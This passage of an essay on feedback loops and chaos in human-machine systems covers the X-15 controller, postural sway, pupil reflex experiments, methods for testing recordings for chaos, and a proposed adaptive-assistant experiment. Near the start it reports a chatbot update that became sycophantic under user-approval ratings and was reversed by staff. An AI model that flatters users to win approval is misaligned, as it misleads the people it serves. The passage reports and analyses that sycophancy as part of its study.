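OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the user figures look good. These measures give the loop a second sensor that doesn't depend on user approval. OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is closer to what matters than a click after one reply but takes longer to measure. Because a longer delay lowers the gain a loop can tolerate, a developer who waits for long-term results should also make smaller changes in response to them.

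### Why one correction is not an oscillation

The chatbot became more flattering and then returned to its earlier behavior. This episode doesn't show whether the loop would settle smoothly, overshoot or oscillate indefinitely, because all three patterns can begin with a deviation and a correction. Staff also caused the reversal by overriding the training process. If they had let it continue, the next round of ratings might have made the model even more flattering, or users might have tired of the praise and rated it lower.

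To find an oscillation, a researcher would need a dated series of model versions, each scored for sycophancy on the same prompts by the same method. The researcher would also need the weight of each reward signal, to distinguish a swing caused by the loop from a change of policy. Keeping an unchanged older model available to some users would help show whether users' tastes were shifting for other reasons.

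Even a complete record would take a long time to build up. The fastest possible oscillation reverses with each version, so at one update every ten weeks, three full cycles would take a little over a year. With one round of delay, the worked model oscillates with a period of six rounds at the stability limit, and three cycles would take about three and a half years. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model and the training method.

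Insulin pumps produce much better data, with up to 288 glucose readings a day from each user. But glucose rises after every meal, so a chart can show regular swings even if the loop is stable. Nights without food are a fairer test. If the swings continue for several hours on many nights with nothing to provoke them, the loop is a more likely cause than the meals.

The clearest record of an oscillation comes from the X-15. The flight recording from one of the two earlier incidents shows the controller's servo moving in a sawtooth pattern, which a motor traces when it runs at full speed in one direction and then the other. The recording covers repeated reversals, and engineers know the servo speed limit that produced the pattern.

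### What incident records leave out

An incident report can show that a mechanism is possible and how much harm it can do. The X-15 accident shows both for a controller that raises its own gain, because engineers had seen the same saturation problem on earlier flights and could explain it. The accident is much weaker evidence of how often such controllers fail. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only fatal aerospace flight accident on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The absence of others could mean that adaptive controllers are safe, or that few aircraft have carried them.

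For the X-15, unusually, the number of flights is known. But if each flight carried the same risk, one loss in 65 flights is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 12. Any estimate would apply only to this controller in this aircraft.

Mild problems are even harder to count. NASA reports that the gain strayed from its intended value on every X-15 flight, usually with no consequence. Nobody would have filed an incident report about that, and NASA knew only because instruments recorded the gain throughout. People are probably also more likely to report a change in a chatbot when it happens quickly. The April update reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days, so they could compare it with the version they had used earlier that week. If the same change had arrived in small steps over a year, they might not have noticed anything going wrong at any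 point.

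## Whether chaos has been shown in human-machine data

Chaos is much harder to recognise than the X-15 servo's oscillation, which engineers could identify on sight from its repeating sawtooth. An irregular recording can have many other causes, such as shaking hands, lapses in attention, or a change of strategy halfway through a task. A short recording may also end before a long cycle has repeated. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (Bradley and Kantz, 2015) explains that in chaos, unlike in noise, two nearly identical states should have similar short-term futures.

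### Testing a recording

A recording usually contains one quantity, such as a cursor position, while the state of the loop includes others that nobody measured. The first step is to replace the missing quantities with earlier values of the same signal, spaced s apart:

[y(t), y(t−s), y(t−2s), …, y(t−(m−1)s)]

Each list is a point in a space of m dimensions. In the worked model with a one-round delay, for instance, both the current and previous amounts of help are needed to determine the next. In theory, the reconstructed path has the same structure as the real one if m is more than twice the system's dimension and the recording is endless and free of noise. Analysts often choose the shortest spacing at which the signal is uncorrelated with its delayed copy. They then raise m until nearby points stay close when the lists get longer.

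The second step is to estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent. A program finds pairs of nearby points from different times and measures how fast they separate. Bradley and Kantz call such estimates unstable because they depend heavily on the program's settings, the noise and the length of the recording.

Noise alone can produce a positive estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. For example, the additive loop with a one-round delay and a gain of 0.8 has a true exponent of −0.11, so neighbouring histories converge when there is no noise. When random reading errors with a standard deviation of 1 are added, two histories 0.1 apart receive different errors and are typically about 1.1 apart one round later. A program that treats this jump as exponential growth will report a large positive exponent.

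The third step is to repeat the analysis on surrogate data, which guards against this mistake. To make a surrogate, the analyst splits the recording into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them together again. Further adjustments restore the original set of values. The surrogate keeps the spectrum, and therefore the correlation between values at any two moments, but loses any other rule that links one value to the next. If the same program finds chaos in the surrogates, analysts can dismiss the original finding, as *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times* explains. A test at the 5% level needs 19 surrogates, by the formula in *Discrimination power of measures for nonlinearity in a time series*, because the original then has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the most extreme result by luck.

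The chaotic tutoring rule described earlier, 4h(1 − h), is a good test case. Its successive values are uncorrelated, so its spectrum looks like that of pure noise. Two nearly equal values are followed by nearly equal values in the original series, but by values that differ by 0.41 on average in a surrogate. A forecast based on the most similar earlier value therefore works for the original and fails for the surrogates.

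Real data can differ from their surrogates without being chaotic. A difference rules out only a linear random process whose statistics stay constant. A noisy limit cycle would also differ from its surrogates, as would a recording in which the person changed strategy. Bradley and Kantz call the second case the nonstationarity trap. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes one remedy, which is to divide the recording into steady segments and make surrogates for each. Badly made surrogates also cause false positives. *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* (1996) traces some of these false positives to a simple method of restoring the original values.

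The last step is to repeat the whole analysis with other values of m and s, with fewer samples, and with each half of the recording separately. A result that appears at only one setting is probably an artefact.

All this takes a lot of data. One suggested minimum for estimating a system's dimension D is 42^D points, which is 1,764 points for two dimensions and about 74,000 for three. Reconstructing the state from a single signal requires more. An insulin pump's glucose sensor produces 1,764 readings in about six days, but a model retrained monthly would take 147 years to produce as many versions. Beyond a certain rate, faster sampling adds little information because readings taken a moment apart are nearly the same.

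### Chaos in standing still

People sway slightly even when they try to stand still, and several groups have estimated positive Lyapunov exponents from this sway. *Microchaos in human postural balance* (Milton, Insperger and colleagues, 2018) lists published estimates for people standing with their eyes closed. They range from below zero to 1.9, with values of 0.063 and 0.1 in between. If these are all rates per second, a small difference between two sway paths doubles in 11 seconds at 0.063 and in less than half a second at 1.9. The range is too wide to tell much about how chaotic the sway is, or whether it is chaotic at all.

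Milton and colleagues argue that the chaos is real and propose a mechanism with three parts. The nervous system corrects a tilt only after a delay, it doesn't respond to tilts inside a sensory dead zone, and it updates the corrective force at intervals. Without the intervals, their simplest model is

x′(t) = x(t) − G·h·Int(x(t−τ)/h)

where x is the tilt, G the gain, h the edge of the dead zone and τ the delay. Int drops the fraction, so a tilt smaller than h brings no correction. The body then tips further at an exponential rate, and any small difference between two tilts grows with it. The delayed correction eventually brings the body back, which produces a limit cycle.

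Updating at intervals makes the cycle irregular because each correction starts slightly late, by an amount that depends on where the threshold crossing falls between two updates. Each timing difference carries over into the next swing. Milton and colleagues calculate exponents of about 0.02 to 0.2 for a fuller model of standing, with a dead zone of 0.1° and updates every 0.005 to 0.03 seconds. An electronic circuit built on the simpler model was also sensitive to its starting state.

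This work shows that a plausible controller can be chaotic and that its exponents match the lower published estimates. The match is weak evidence about people, because random variation in the muscles or senses could produce similar estimates. Milton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate their estimation method is for such a system. The fluctuations are small, and in the model they don't affect whether the person stays upright.

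### Random timing in stick balancing

Zgonnikov, Lubashevsky and colleagues (2014), in *To react or not to react?*, argue that people decide when to act partly at random. Ten people used a mouse to balance a virtual stick that had no inertia but fell over if left alone. With a fast stick, nine of the ten kept the mouse still for between 22% and 42% of the time. This is intermittent control, in which the operator waits, corrects and waits again. Asai, Tasaka and colleagues (2009), in *A Model of Postural Control in Quiet Standing*, propose that switching control on and off compensates for the instability that delay causes.

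If people acted at a fixed threshold blurred by noise, the angles at which they started to move should cluster around that threshold in a bell curve. Zgonnikov and colleagues instead found that large starting angles were more common than a bell curve allows. The five most skilled people also often ignored tilts that they could probably see. In the model that Zgonnikov and colleagues propose, the speed v of the hand follows

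v′ = Ω(v)·(Aθ − Bv) + noise

where θ is the angle of the stick and A and B are constants. The factor Ω is close to 0 when the hand is still and close to 1 when it moves, so a resting hand stays at rest until a random nudge sets it going. A larger tilt makes a start more likely. Without the noise, the hand never moves and the stick falls.

Random variation in reaction time is enough to make the swings irregular. The fast stick's tilt grows by a factor of e every 0.3 seconds, so if the person reacts 0.1 seconds later, the tilt to correct is about 40% larger. Successive swings then differ in size even if the person makes every correction in the same way.

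The model reproduced how often each angle, speed and starting angle occurred, but was less accurate on how long people waited and moved. These comparisons can't exclude chaos, because the frequencies don't depend on the order of the values and a deterministic rule could produce the same ones. Each person produced 45,000 cursor readings at each stick speed, which may be enough for a surrogate test that uses their order.

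The equation belongs to a family called **dynamical trap** models, in which the operator leaves a system alone while it is close enough to the goal. In *Extended phase space description of human-controlled systems dynamics*, Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky (2012) also apply the idea to the operator's own actions, so that a driver keeps the same acceleration until it is clearly wrong. In their strongest version of the trap, the goal is never a stable fixed point, and simulations without noise produced either a limit cycle or swings that grew without bound. The model has three linked variables, which is enough for chaos in principle, but they report none. On this account, the irregularity of real operators would have to come from noise or something the model leaves out.

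### A pupil in an electronic loop

A better test lets the researcher control one side of the loop. Longtin and Milton (1988), in *Complex Oscillations in the Human Pupil Light Reflex*, did this with ten people's pupils. A camera measured the pupil's area, and a circuit switched on a light whenever the area lay between two thresholds. The light made the pupil shrink after roughly 0.4 seconds, including a 0.1-second delay in the equipment. The light then went off and the pupil widened again. Mathematicians had already proved that this kind of feedback produces chaos at some settings.

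With one threshold, the pupil oscillated regularly, and the model predicted the average period to within 20%. With both thresholds set in a suitable range, the light flashed twice per cycle, again as predicted. Longtin and Milton then set the thresholds just past the point where the model predicted a period doubling. For about seven seconds, large and small swings followed one another roughly as predicted, and the pattern took about 2.2 times as long to repeat as the simple oscillation. After that, the swings no longer matched the model.

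The likely reason is that the pupil's own properties kept changing. Increasing the pupil's maximum area in the dark by only 5% brought the model closer to the recording. The measured values moved from cycle to cycle among several regions of the model, each with its own pattern. Longtin's thesis, *Nonlinear Oscillations, Noise and Chaos in Neural Delayed Feedback* (1989), attributes much of the irregularity to noise and temporary effects rather than chaos. The recordings therefore did not establish chaos, even though the feedback rule was known, the reflex was fast and chaos was mathematically possible in the system.

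### Loops with an adaptive assistant

The pupil circuit followed a fixed rule rather than adapting to its user. A single search of arXiv preprints from January 2025 onwards for chaos in loops with an adaptive assistant and real users returned seven papers, and none of the matching passages contained a claim of chaos. The search did not cover older papers, news or the wider web, so it can't rule out such a claim, but it found none to which the test above could be applied.

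Two of the seven papers illustrate the lack of data that could show chaos. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) offers conjectures about how people's thinking drifts over repeated conversations with AI. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares people's decisions before and after misleading advice. This separates the effect of the advice from the person's initial ability, but two measurements are far too few to reveal an oscillation, let alone chaos.

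The recordings from the bar game are longer, with 2,400 samples in each 40-second trial. But a hand makes far fewer than 2,400 separate movements in that time, and the theory predicts that the game settles.

### Crossing a predicted threshold

Changing the loop in an experiment can provide stronger evidence than recording an unchanged loop for longer. In *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays*, Rasman, Forbes and colleagues (2021) strapped 13 people to a robot that moved their bodies in response to the force of their feet, with an added delay of 20 to 500 milliseconds. Earlier models had predicted that nobody could balance with more than about 300 to 340 milliseconds of added delay. The variance of the sway speed rose about 300-fold between delays of 20 and 400 milliseconds, and everyone hit the limits of the simulator at every delay of 200 milliseconds or more.

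Practice also raised the threshold. In a second experiment, 16 people trained with a 400-millisecond delay for 100 minutes over five days. The share of time they stayed within the limits rose from 64% to 97%, although their sway remained far larger than normal. These measurements show that delay destabilises people and that they adapt to it, but the size of the sway can't show whether its period doubled.

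A similar experiment could use an adaptive assistant that sets the amount of help in a short, repeated task. The researcher would first hold the help at several fixed levels and measure the person's load at each. This gives the quantities in the worked model, so the researcher can write down a prediction for that person before closing the loop. Suppose the person's load without help is 3 units above the target. Under the multiplicative rule, the predictions are:

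| Learning rate η | R | Predicted help, relative to the suitable amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.8 | Settles at 1 |
| 0.77 | 2.3 | Alternates between 0.41 and 1.59 |
| 0.87 | 2.6 | Cycles through four levels |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | Irregular, between 0.03 and 2.46 |

The help should settle at all four rates for someone whose load is only 1.8 units above the target. Predicting who will oscillate at which rate is a much harder test of a theory than fitting it to an irregular recording afterwards.

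The first transition, from a stable loop to a two-step cycle, is the easiest to detect. When R is just below 2, noise can also make a stable loop alternate, but the amounts of help then form one cluster around 1, while a two-step cycle produces two clusters with a gap between them. The prediction at R = 2.3 also holds if the measured load is off by about 10%. The prediction of a four-step cycle is much more sensitive to such errors. If the excess load is really 3.2 instead of 3, the third rate falls in the chaotic range.

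The researcher can run a separate check by varying the assistant's delay. Under the additive rule, a person with a loop gain of 0.8 should settle when the assistant responds one round late and oscillate about every ten rounds when it responds two rounds late. Longtin found that noise postpones the onset of oscillation in the pupil model, so the researcher should compare the results with simulations that include the person's measured variability.

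Each person should try the settings in random order and in short blocks, with their load measured again between blocks because practice can move the threshold. In some blocks, the assistant should replay the help from an earlier run, whatever the person does. If the person's response keeps oscillating while the replayed help is steady, the oscillation doesn't come from the loop. The limits on help should be wide because a ceiling can turn chaos into a short cycle.

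One hundred rounds should be enough to find two clusters, and at ten seconds a round they take 17 minutes. Collecting 1,764 rounds would take almost five hours, during which the person would learn and tire. But the researcher knows the assistant's rule exactly and only has to measure the user's half of the loop. Combining the measured loads with that rule gives a curve that relates the current amount of help to the next, and the average logarithm of the curve's absolute slope is the Lyapunov exponent. This calculation assumes that the person's load depends only on the current help. To support a claim of chaos, the exponent would have to stay positive across the uncertainty in the measured loads, and the curve would have to forecast new rounds better than it forecasts their surrogates.
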